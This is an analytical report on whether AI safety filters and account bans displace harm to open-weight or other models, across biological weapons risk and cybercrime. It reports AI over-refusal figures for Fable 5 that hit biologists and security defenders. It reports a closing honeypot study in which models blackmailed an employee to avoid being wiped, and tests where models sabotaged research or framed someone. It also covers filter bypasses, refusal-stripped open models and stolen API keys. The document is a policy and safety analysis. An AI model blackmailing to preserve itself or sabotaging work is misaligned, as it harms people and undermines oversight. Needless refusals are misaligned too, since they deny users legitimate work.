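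*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor that works in two stages. A classifier that needs little computing screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to one that needs more. The first stage can be oversensitive because a false alarm uses some extra computing but does not annoy the user. The new system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, or 500 conversations per million, whereas the old one added 3,800 refusals per million. It needed about a fortieth of the computing of the researchers' single-stage baseline classifier. None of the people hired to attack it found a "universal" jailbreak, a single method that reliably gets detailed answers to every test question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This is a demanding definition of failure, because an attacker may not need every answer.

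OpenAI has also put monitors on its models. In April 2025 it reported that one monitor would have blocked 98.7% of the risky biology requests its testers had flagged. OpenAI acknowledged that the test left out people who reword a request after a refusal, which is what a serious attacker would do.

All of these figures come from systems older than the filters on the most capable current models, and the published numbers for those newer filters are less useful. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic expected many mistaken blocks and accepted them because its tests suggested that the model could give a malicious user significant help. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier with more carefully drawn exceptions, which reduced biology-related blocks by about 85%, but it did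 not give the rate before or after the change. The 0.05% from January is therefore not Fable's false-refusal rate, which could be much higher among people who ask about biology.

Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so most professional biologists could not use Fable for their research. They can apply for Claude Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards for vetted users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the newest pair.

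### Where blocked users go first

When Fable's classifier blocks a request, a weaker Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, answers instead. This probably reduces switching, since users who get a reasonable answer have less reason to look elsewhere. It also keeps the conversation where Anthropic can see it.

It is less clear how much weaker Opus 5 is in the areas that matter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes scores on a test of practical virology problems. Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59, while human experts averaged 0.22. On an older version of the test, Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5, 0.59 to 0.56. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, so the test gives little reason to think the fallback model knows less virology. The gap may be larger on long tasks that require planning, and Opus 5 presumably has its own filters.

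Some legitimate users leave. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because its safeguards kept interrupting them. Losing these users is a drawback of the filter, but it doesn't displace harm, because they meant none. It does suggest that people readily switch models when a filter gets in their way.

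### How far behind open models are

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts the best open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Estimates from mid-2026 range from 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability compared.

Anthropic added extra biological safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI added them to ChatGPT Agent in July. If the estimate that open models lag by 6 to 12 months is right, open models with about the same general ability as Opus 4 arrived between November 2025 and May 2026. The filter on Opus 4 may have delayed biological misuse of models this capable by little more than that lag.

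However, a model's general ability is an imperfect guide to how much it can help with biology. The estimates are based mostly on common benchmarks, and an open model could match a closed one at mathematics and coding but be much weaker in virology.

Concordia AI and Z.AI (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, also point out that running and modifying the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise. They expect misuse of those models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Z.AI releases open models, so it has an interest in the question, but the point seems right. A novice with a laptop has to use a much smaller model, which is further behind the frontier than the headline lag suggests.

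### How distillation narrows the gap

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. This is often much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used its R1 model to help produce about 800,000 training examples and trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on them. The student scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek trained the same Qwen model by trial and error, without R1's answers.

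A company can distil its own models, as DeepSeek did here, or somebody else's. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It is hard to tell how much recent progress in open models comes from such copying, because these companies also do a great deal of original research.

Filters on the teacher offer some protection here. If a classifier blocks an answer about a dangerous virus, nobody can use that answer to train a student. But the filter lets through general scientific reasoning and ordinary laboratory knowledge, which a student can combine with what it learned elsewhere. Training on the teacher's answers also doesn't give the student the teacher's classifiers, so any safeguards on the student depend on its developer. Distillation shortens the lag but cannot remove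 it, because the teacher has to exist first.

### Open models with their refusals removed

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) gives the largest academic count of language models with altered safeguards. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered" and found 8,608 model pages.

Nobody confirmed that all of these models had weaker safeguards. The search terms included "roleplay" and "unlock", which could pick up models that still refused unsafe requests. More than half of the pages offered models in a format for home computers, and many of those were probably repackaged copies. Sokhansanj tested 20 of the modified models with unsafe requests. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests, while unmodified models complied with 19.2%. Models with 14 billion parameters sometimes complied as often as models five times their size.

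These tests measured how willing models were to comply with requests. A small model that agrees to everything may still give a would-be attacker wrong or useless answers. The requests also covered subjects such as election disinformation and crime rather than the long technical process of making a weapon.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives a better idea of how many different models there are. It used an AI classifier to sort 17,727 candidate Hugging Face pages from January 2024 to March 2026, and counted 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies. Producers released about 89 originals a month until November 2025, when a tool that automates making them appeared, and about 338 a month afterwards.

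10a Labs stress that the copies make the supply very hard to remove, because deleting an original leaves its copies in other accounts and on other sites. They also report that three accounts had made 52% of the copies, so a host could remove thousands of files by acting against a few large accounts. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. Removing such accounts would be only a partial remedy, because others could make the copies again, though that would take effort.

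Most of these uncensored models are small, which is some reassurance about biology. About 41% have between 3 and 8 billion parameters. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications using uncensored models. The main categories were chatbots, cybersecurity tools, document processing and sexual content, and biology was not among them.

Users without powerful computers can still rent access to uncensored models. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among 529 on a large service that rents out access to AI models. But 10a Labs describe a company that now sells access to several, so a customer needs neither hardware nor technical skill. A service like this could monitor its users, but it has less reason to if the lack of restrictions is its selling point.

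It is unknown how many people blocked by a hosted model would turn to any of these, partly because developers can't monitor open models, as the US public radio station WYSU (2026) notes.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using made-up numbers throughout, that 100 people each attempt a biological attack. Suppose also that an attempt succeeds 1% of the time without AI, 3% with an unfiltered hosted model, and 2% with an open-weight model.

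If everyone uses the hosted model, the expected number of successes is 3. One of those would have happened anyway, so the model adds 2. Now a filter blocks all 100 people. Eighty switch to the open model and 20 carry on without AI:

expected successes = 80 × 2% + 20 × 1% = 1.8

successes added by AI = 1.8 − 1 = 0.8

The filter took away the 2 added successes, and 0.8 came back through the open model. The displacement ratio is 0.4, and the filter removes 60% of the added successes. Then the open model catches up, and attempts with it also succeed 3% of the time:

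expected successes = 80 × 3% + 20 × 1% = 2.6

successes added by AI = 2.6 − 1 = 1.6

The ratio has risen to 0.8, so the filter now removes only 20%. The filter does not affect the one success that needs no AI. Counting that success, the filter reduces total successes by 40% at first and by about 13% after the open model catches up.

By then there will probably be a better hosted model. Suppose attempts with it succeed 5% of the time, so that without a filter it would add 4 successes per 100 people. With a filter, 80 of those people switch to the open model, which still adds 1.6 successes. The ratio is back to 0.4, and the developer can again say that its filter removes 60% of the added harm. But expected successes with the filter in place have risen from 1.8 to 2.6. A filter can keep preventing the same share of the added harm while the danger grows, because the growth comes from the open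 models.

The example also treats an attempt with an open model as no worse than one with a hosted model. But the developer of a hosted model might notice a worrying series of requests and alert the authorities, and loses that chance when the person switches to an open model.

### What novices achieved with mid-2025 models

The example assumes that AI triples an attacker's chance of success. The best direct test of whether AI helps novices at all is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. In a real laboratory, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks resembling steps needed to produce a virus. Half could use the internet and leading AI models from mid-2025, and the rest could use only the internet.

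The models made no statistically significant difference to how many participants completed the core set of tasks. Of those with AI, 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those without it, or about four people and five people. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant either. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

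So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Even if ten people in the AI group had finished, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The trial still makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models turned novices into competent virologists. Most participants failed with or without AI, and much of the difficulty of laboratory work seems to come from manual skills that written answers don't teach.

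If the AI models of 2025 added little to a novice's chance of success, then blocking novices prevented little harm, and little harm could have moved to open models of similar ability. The numerator and denominator of the displacement ratio would both be close to zero, so the ratio would mean almost nothing. This would weaken both the claim that filters prevented amateur bioweapons attacks in 2025 and the claim that open models made those filters worthless.

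The trial provides much less evidence about the present. With a lag of 3 to 12 months, the best open models of December 2026 should be comparable to hosted models released between December 2025 and September 2026, all newer than those in the trial. The trial also covered only novices. A trained biologist already has the manual skills and could gain more than a novice from advice on how to use them.

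### What newer system cards report

Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon. It crosses the higher one if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new type.

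In September 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the lower threshold, while admitting that this is hard to establish. It judged that the model fell short of the higher one. Biology experts who worked with an early version without safeguards gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for usefulness, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

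In a harmless exercise on a related skill, five biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using AI models and had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the five specialised in plant diseases. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best team of non-specialists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. No team worked without AI, so the exercise can't show how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

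The model also made serious mistakes. Reviewers found quantities that were wrong by a factor of ten or more and figures that it had guessed. It understated practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Users who knew the subject tended to catch these errors, while others carried them into their plans. This fits the result of the novice trial and suggests that people with some training gain the most.

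The newest model, Mythos 5.2, also seems not to have crossed the higher threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic on this but doubts that tests for the threshold would give any warning of a sudden jump in capability.

This is reasonable evidence that hosted models now help more than those of mid-2025 did, but most of it concerns planning rather than laboratory work, and it comes from the company that sells the model. If the help is real, filters can prevent more harm than they could in 2025, but more harm will also become possible again when open models catch up.

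### Removing dangerous material before training

A filter on a hosted model resembles a scrubber because the dangerous ability is still in the model and the developer has to block dangerous outputs. The closest counterpart to low-sulfur fuel is removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. They trained one model on all the data. For the others, they first removed documents that might teach knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

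The researchers used an AI model to list technical terms from about 24,000 biology documents. They kept every training document that contained fewer than two of those terms, which was more than 90% of them. The strictest filter deleted the rest. A milder filter used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the final phase of training and restored nearly half of them, since many were ordinary biology. The classifier took less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

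The researchers then tested the models' knowledge using a public multiple-choice test, whose questions are harmless in themselves but cover subjects close to dangerous ones. The filtered models did badly, as intended, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The more important test was whether further training could restore the missing material. Earlier safeguards for open models usually fail within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. That is a great improvement, although 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data. A group with more text and computing power could train the models further than the researchers did.

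Filtering weakens a model in ways that tests of general ability don't measure. The strictest filter removed about one document in twelve, most of them probably harmless, and a model trained on the rest will be poor at some of the biology that vaccine researchers need. A developer that hosts its model can give those researchers a version with looser safeguards, but one that releases its weights would have to train a second model and keep it private.

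### What a filtered model can still do

Models trained on filtered data could still use the missing information when O'Brien and colleagues supplied it along with the question, as a search tool might. A second technique, circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped against this. But none of the defences they tried held up against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

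This weakness probably matters less for novices, who would have to find and recognise the right documents. It matters more for open models that work as agents, because an agent can search for them itself.

Later evidence on filtering is mixed. Casper and colleagues cite a second research group that used it to reduce what models know about biological risks, but they also cite Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, who found that the filtering used for gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, was ineffective. Casper and colleagues suggest that the details of the method matter a great deal, but developers seldom publish how much data they removed, which makes the results hard to compare. Filtering seems to give lasting protection only when it removes a whole field of science rather than a narrow topic. It is also unclear whether larger models need stricter filters, since they may be able to work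 out missing facts from related ones.

The OpenAI team mainly wanted to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make gpt-oss. They retrained it for biological tasks with access to a web browser and compared it with other models. It did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model from 2025, and at most slightly better than existing open models. Releasing it therefore added little to what a user blocked by a hosted model's filters could already get.

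The same comparison shows the main limit of filtering by a single developer. In the invented example, blocked users who turned to an open model that gave no help with biology would keep their original 1% chance, and the displacement ratio would fall to zero. But blocked users can choose among all the open models, and will presumably choose one that helps. Filtering therefore reduces displacement only if all the best open models have it, and older unfiltered models remain available even if new ones are filtered. The IMO could require all ships to switch to cleaner fuel at the same time because ships burn their fuel and have to buy more, whereas a model file can be used indefinitely.

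### Which laws reach open-weight developers

The European Union's AI Act applies to open-weight developers but excuses them from some of the paperwork it requires of others, unless their model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of models with systemic risk have to assess and reduce serious risks, whether or not they release the weights. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

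California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, with no exemption for open weights. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which include expert-level help with biological weapons. The law does not require developers to filter their training data or keep a dangerous model private. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027.

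The thresholds may miss some of the models that matter most. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of active parameters by the number of training tokens and by six. For DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest open models when it came out in December 2024, this gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. Newer open models are larger, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities justify it. But distillation, which trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, lets a developer reach a given level of ability with less computing, so a threshold based on computing will tend to apply to the teacher before the student.

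People who remove the refusals from someone else's model are even harder to regulate. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model generally takes on its developer's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so few if any of the 1,055 producers 10a Labs counted are likely to have those duties.

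The original developer of an open-weight model can act only before release, because it can't add a classifier later or take the model back. For this reason, Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend in their voluntary framework that developers of open models respond to warning signs in testing at a lower level of ability than developers of hosted models do. They note that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models.

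## Cybercrime: banned accounts and restricted models

Biological attackers are too rare to follow from one model to another, but AI companies regularly catch hackers. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and those were only the cases with enough detail to study. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish threat reports on how hackers used their models, but much less is known about what those hackers did after losing access.

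### Four groups that lost access

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had banned a cluster of Chinese-language ChatGPT accounts whose users wanted help with phishing, which means sending messages that trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), the users' activity overlapped with that of groups the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity had already reported on. OpenAI's full report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), gives the cluster as an example of attackers who appeared to use several AI models. The outside research helped identify who held the accounts, but it did not show whether the group was any less active after losing them.

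Google reported some later activity by TEMP.Hex, a hacking group linked to China. The group had used Gemini and other AI tools to collect details about particular people, including some in Pakistan, and Google disabled the assets associated with it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that Google saw no attacks resulting directly from this research, but that the group soon added similar targets in Pakistan to its campaign. It is unclear whether the group added them before or after Google disabled the assets. Since the group already had other AI tools, the new targets don't show that any work moved away from Gemini.

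The most capable of the four may be a Russian-speaking espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 and links to the Russian state-linked group Midnight Blizzard. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes how the group used Claude to automate much of its spying on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The account of this case mentions no other company's model. Microsoft published its own research on one of the group's methods in July 2026, so a second company could see some of the attacks from outside. But Anthropic doesn't say when it banned the group, so the group's activity before and after the ban can't be compared.

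GTG-50020 is a Russian-speaking criminal group that used to attack hotel-booking and financial technology companies. It then broke into an AI vendor and stole the vendor's API keys for several companies' models. An API key lets software use a model and charges the key's owner. The group immediately switched to the stolen keys. It then attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic could connect these campaigns because the group ran them from the same infrastructure. There seems to be no public account of what the group did after Anthropic intervened.

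At least three of the four groups could therefore use more than one model. This makes it easier for them to continue after a ban, but it also means that much of their activity on other models would have happened without one. Nobody has measured whether that activity rose after a ban.

Some banned users come back. OpenAI caught an influence operation, probably Russian, that had returned after an earlier ban and was using ChatGPT to write prompts for other models that generate video.

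### Attackers on other people's accounts

Stolen keys let attackers stay on the same model. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic says all the keys came from its customers' systems, not its own.

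Like users who get past a filter, these attackers kept using the same model, so the number of closed accounts overstates how much harm the bans removed. The filters still apply to requests made with a stolen key, but closing the attacker's own account doesn't stop those requests, and closing the account the key belongs to cuts off an innocent customer.

The customer whose key is stolen is also a new victim. If bans drive attackers to steal keys, the customers' losses count as displaced harm. But Anthropic gives other reasons for the thefts. Criminals can resell the keys, run attacks at the owner's expense, and hide their identity behind the owner's, so keys would be worth stealing even if no developer banned anyone.

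### Why leaving and giving up look the same

A developer sees only its own service. Suppose it bans 100 attackers, each of whom would have caused one unit of harm, and 20 return under new names and carry on as before. The other 80 disappear from its records, so the harm on its service falls by 80 units. What happened elsewhere could be any of these:

| What the 80 did (invented example) | Harm added elsewhere | Displacement ratio |
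|---|---|---|
| Gave up | 0 | 0 |
| Moved to a model half as useful | 40 | 0.5 |
| Moved to an equally useful model | 80 | 1 |

The developer's records would be identical in all three cases. The number of bans wouldn't distinguish them either, because a rise could mean more attackers, better detection or the same people returning more often.

Anthropic says it has a similar limit in its work on influence operations, because it loses visibility once an operation goes live. It then relies on public reporting and data from other companies to learn what happened. Hackers who leave are even harder to track because they don't usually publish their work.

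Cybercriminals do leave some traces. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes Russian-speaking criminals who posted evidence of their activities on the messaging service Telegram. A companion case study with the same title and year reports that indicators from a banned Korean-language cluster matched an earlier report by the security company Trellix. Investigators used this evidence to work out who the attackers were. The same sources could in principle show whether a group slowed down after a ban, but a researcher would have to separate the ban's effect from those of arrests, new tools or a change of plans.

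### Criminal chatbots sold as unrestricted

Criminal marketplaces sell chatbots that supposedly answer anything, so they are an obvious place to go when another chatbot refuses a request. One of these chatbots, Xanthorox, was marketed as an independent AI, but Google's investigators found that it relied on commercial models, according to a TechAfrica News (2026) summary of the February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). The investigators also described a black market in AI access, supplied partly by exposed API keys.

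Someone who buys such a service after a hosted model refuses may therefore end up using a hosted model again, through a middleman. The model's developers can still filter the requests, and they can disrupt the service by closing the accounts it depends on. Google says it disabled accounts in response. Such a service is a much less reliable way to avoid safety filters than an open-weight model on a private computer.

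Other sellers cheat their customers. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 offered cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic login details. Those customers wanted a discount and weren't necessarily criminals, but a criminal looking for an unrestricted chatbot has to deal with the same sort of seller, and the risk of fraud may put some off.

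Very little is known about how many people use criminal chatbots or what they achieve with them. Sellers have an incentive to exaggerate, and nobody seems to have published a reliable count of customers. 10a Labs found many cybersecurity tools running on uncensored models, but it counted products rather than users, and many of the tools may serve legitimate security testers. As open-weight models improve, sellers will have less need for commercial models, whose providers can cut them off.

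### Keeping the strongest models back

In April 2026 Anthropic went further than filtering and withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing security flaws. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that the attack's 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours.

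In June Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and kept Mythos 5, the less filtered version, for Glasswing partners. At that time, flagged requests to Fable went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. This forced users onto a weaker model but kept them on Anthropic's own servers, so Anthropic could count how often they then got harmful help from Opus 4.8. It can't do that for users who leave.

Three days after the release, the US government placed export controls on both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's filters. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it suspended both models for everybody because it couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Developers rarely withdraw a leading model from all users at once, so the suspension was a good opportunity to study where people went, but no such study seems to exist.

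The bypass shows how a filter can block a task without preventing much harm. The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic reports that less capable models found the same flaws, and that all eight other models it tested could write the same demonstration, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in making the bypass look minor. But if its tests are right, an attacker blocked from this task could have done it just as well with another model, so relative success was 1.

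Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks that technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Judging by Anthropic's own evidence, the change probably hindered users more than attackers. The company is drafting a scale for rating such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would take this into account, because one of its four criteria is how much a bypass lets a user do beyond what other available tools already allow.

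OpenAI has restricted access too. *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the company first previewed GPT-5.6 Sol to a small vetted group in June, at the US government's request. In August, OpenAI delayed its next model, Astra, after testing showed critical hacking abilities.

Restricting a model can make targets of the organisations that have it. GTG-50020 attacked AI companies partly to reach an unreleased model, and Anthropic reports other attempts to reach restricted models through vendors, evaluators and vetted-access programmes. Some of those attacks would probably not have happened if the models had been on general sale. But the stolen keys were valuable anyway, so it would be wrong to blame all thirty attacks on the restriction.

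### When a weaker model costs the attacker something

The UK institute's hardest test so far, Zero Energy, gives the clearest evidence that losing access to the best model can matter. It is a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both Astra models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in.

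*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, taking 42.6 hours and costing $429. The institute had spent five months designing, building and securing the network.

The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so these results don't show what a member of the public could do. The test was also easier than a real attack because the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. These conditions don't obviously explain why one model always failed and the others always succeeded.

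In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security testing company Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on other tasks and found a smaller gap. The last column of the table divides Sol's success rate by Astra's, which gives the relative success of an attacker who has to switch from Astra to Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Relative success after switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy (AISI) | 0% | 100% | 0 |
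| FrontierCyber, easy (Irregular) | 14% | 63% | 0.22 |
| FrontierCyber, medium (Irregular) | 15% | 30% | 0.50 |
| FrontierCyber, hard (Irregular) | 17% | 39% | 0.44 |
| FrontierCyber, elite (Irregular) | 0% | 0% | undefined |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | 27% | 59% | 0.46 |

Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty. Still, how much an attacker loses by switching models clearly depends on the task. Blocking the stronger model makes no difference if neither model can do the task, or if both can, as in the Amazon demonstration. A filter on the best model does the most good on tasks in between, such as breaking into a well-defended network.

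Most of the crimes in the threat reports are not of that sort. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models, and every cyber case in its September report involved the less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The newer models' filters may have worked, although Fable was on sale for only the last part of the period and Mythos was never open to the public. The attackers still did a great deal of damage with the weaker models. According to Anthropic, none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique, and some breaches took only two or three hours.

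An attacker who loses access to Astra could also choose an easier victim. The filter would then protect companies with good security, while some of the harm would move to companies without it. Criminologists would call this a change of target. None of the tests can measure it because each model attacks the network it is given.

Filters on the weaker model reduce the benefit of switching too. On a set of attempts to get forbidden cyber help, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Suppose every blocked attacker moves from Astra to Sol, and each success does the same damage. Using the CyScenarioBench results:

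ratio if Sol refuses nothing = 27% ÷ 59% ≈ 0.46

ratio if Sol refuses 59% of requests = 0.41 × 27% ÷ 59% ≈ 0.19

This is only an illustration, since a real attack takes many requests and someone who gets a refusal can try again. But it suggests that developers should keep improving the filters on their older models, since those are the nearest alternative.

Open-weight models remove that second barrier almost entirely. In tests for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, safeguards barely interfered. Price is no obstacle either, since a full-length attempt at a test network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

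Open models' weaker hacking ability is still an obstacle. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 of 32 and then stalled. In July the institute and its US counterpart found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, also trailed the leading American closed models on hacking. If open models remain four to seven months behind, as the institute estimated in mid-2026, one could match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027. The institute warns that its estimate may not hold for the recent large jumps in ability.

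### Defenders who are wrongly refused

Security staff ask many of the same questions as attackers, because they have to find a flaw before they can fix it. As with biology, Anthropic accepted many mistaken blocks on Fable 5. It made the "safety margin", the range of probably harmless requests that are blocked, much larger than in any earlier release.

The available counts of wrongful refusals measure different things:

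- Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* gives Anthropic's figure that requests fell back to the weaker model in under 5% of sessions.
- Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful work, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions about biology and cybersecurity, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.
- On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. It flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology".

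The first two figures can both be right, because most sessions have nothing to do with either subject. The 5% covers all users' sessions and includes correct blocks as well as mistakes. But a security analyst quoted by SecurityBrief US described it as a false-positive rate, and said that a much larger share of their own legitimate requests had triggered the filter. The rate among security questions matters much more to a defender, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have published it.

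Defenders may also trigger filters without asking anything suspicious. Anthropic says the checks on its newer Opus models cover files, search results and other material the model reads, as well as the user's messages. Someone investigating an attack will have files full of suspicious material.

Vetted access is meant to solve this. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted model for approved defenders, after many of them had met high refusal rates across the leading models. Approval can be slow or patchy even for important organisations, and is presumably harder to get for a small company's only security employee. According to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, the US National Security Agency had Mythos Preview while CISA, the agency that protects civilian government networks, did not.

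Defenders who can't get approval may turn to an open-weight model. It will rarely refuse their requests, and it lets them keep confidential data on their own computers, whereas Anthropic requires all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic to be retained for 30 days. No one has counted how many defenders have made this switch.

A defender's use of an unmonitored model is harmless in itself, but the weaker model may miss a flaw that the better one would have found, and an attacker may find it later. The filter would have caused that harm, and it belongs in the displacement ratio, although nobody has estimated its size. Fable 5's filters blocked so many security questions that the harm could be serious, and it would fall mainly on defenders outside the vetted programmes.

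### Losing sight of attackers

While attackers use a hosted model, its developer can learn what they are planning and whom they have attacked. Anthropic says it shared what it learned from its cases with authorities and other companies where appropriate, and worked with victims of the ShinyHunters group to repair the damage.

When attackers switch to open-weight models, victims lose these warnings, so each successful attack does more harm in the displacement formula. If warnings let victims avoid half the damage from an attack, an attack through an unmonitored model does twice as much harm. If every blocked attacker then switched to an open model about as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, with no refusals, the ratio would rise from 0.46 to 0.92, and the filter would prevent hardly any harm overall.

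Half is probably too high, at least for the first victim. When a breach takes two or three hours, a warning is likely to arrive after the data has been stolen. The French-speaking activist continued for a month. Monitoring seems more useful for protecting later victims and for identifying groups that attack many organisations over a long period, such as GTG-20006, though those groups are also among the most able to run their own models.

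Developers can limit what a suspicious user gets without closing the account. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher risk and monitors more of their activity. Anthropic's fallback to a weaker model also keeps the user on its service. These measures suit doubtful cases, including defenders who look like attackers. They are harder to justify for a confirmed criminal, because a developer that leaves the account open to watch it may help with the next attack.

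## Safety training aimed at a particular test

A hacker blocked by one model can take the same request to another, but some misbehaviour comes from the model itself. A developer may find that a model sometimes cheats or blackmails people in a safety test, and train it on similar cases until its score improves. This training displaces harm only if the model then behaves worse in situations unlike the test.

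Most published results instead show misbehaviour that the training never reached, or reached only partly.

### Training Claude not to blackmail

In 2025 Anthropic put AI models in fictional dilemmas and let them act on their own. In one, a model handling a company's email learned that an employee was about to wipe the model and that he was having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the wipe. Researchers call such a scenario a honeypot, because it offers the model an easy but unethical way to reach its goal.

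*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to fix this. Three honeypot tests gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time on average.

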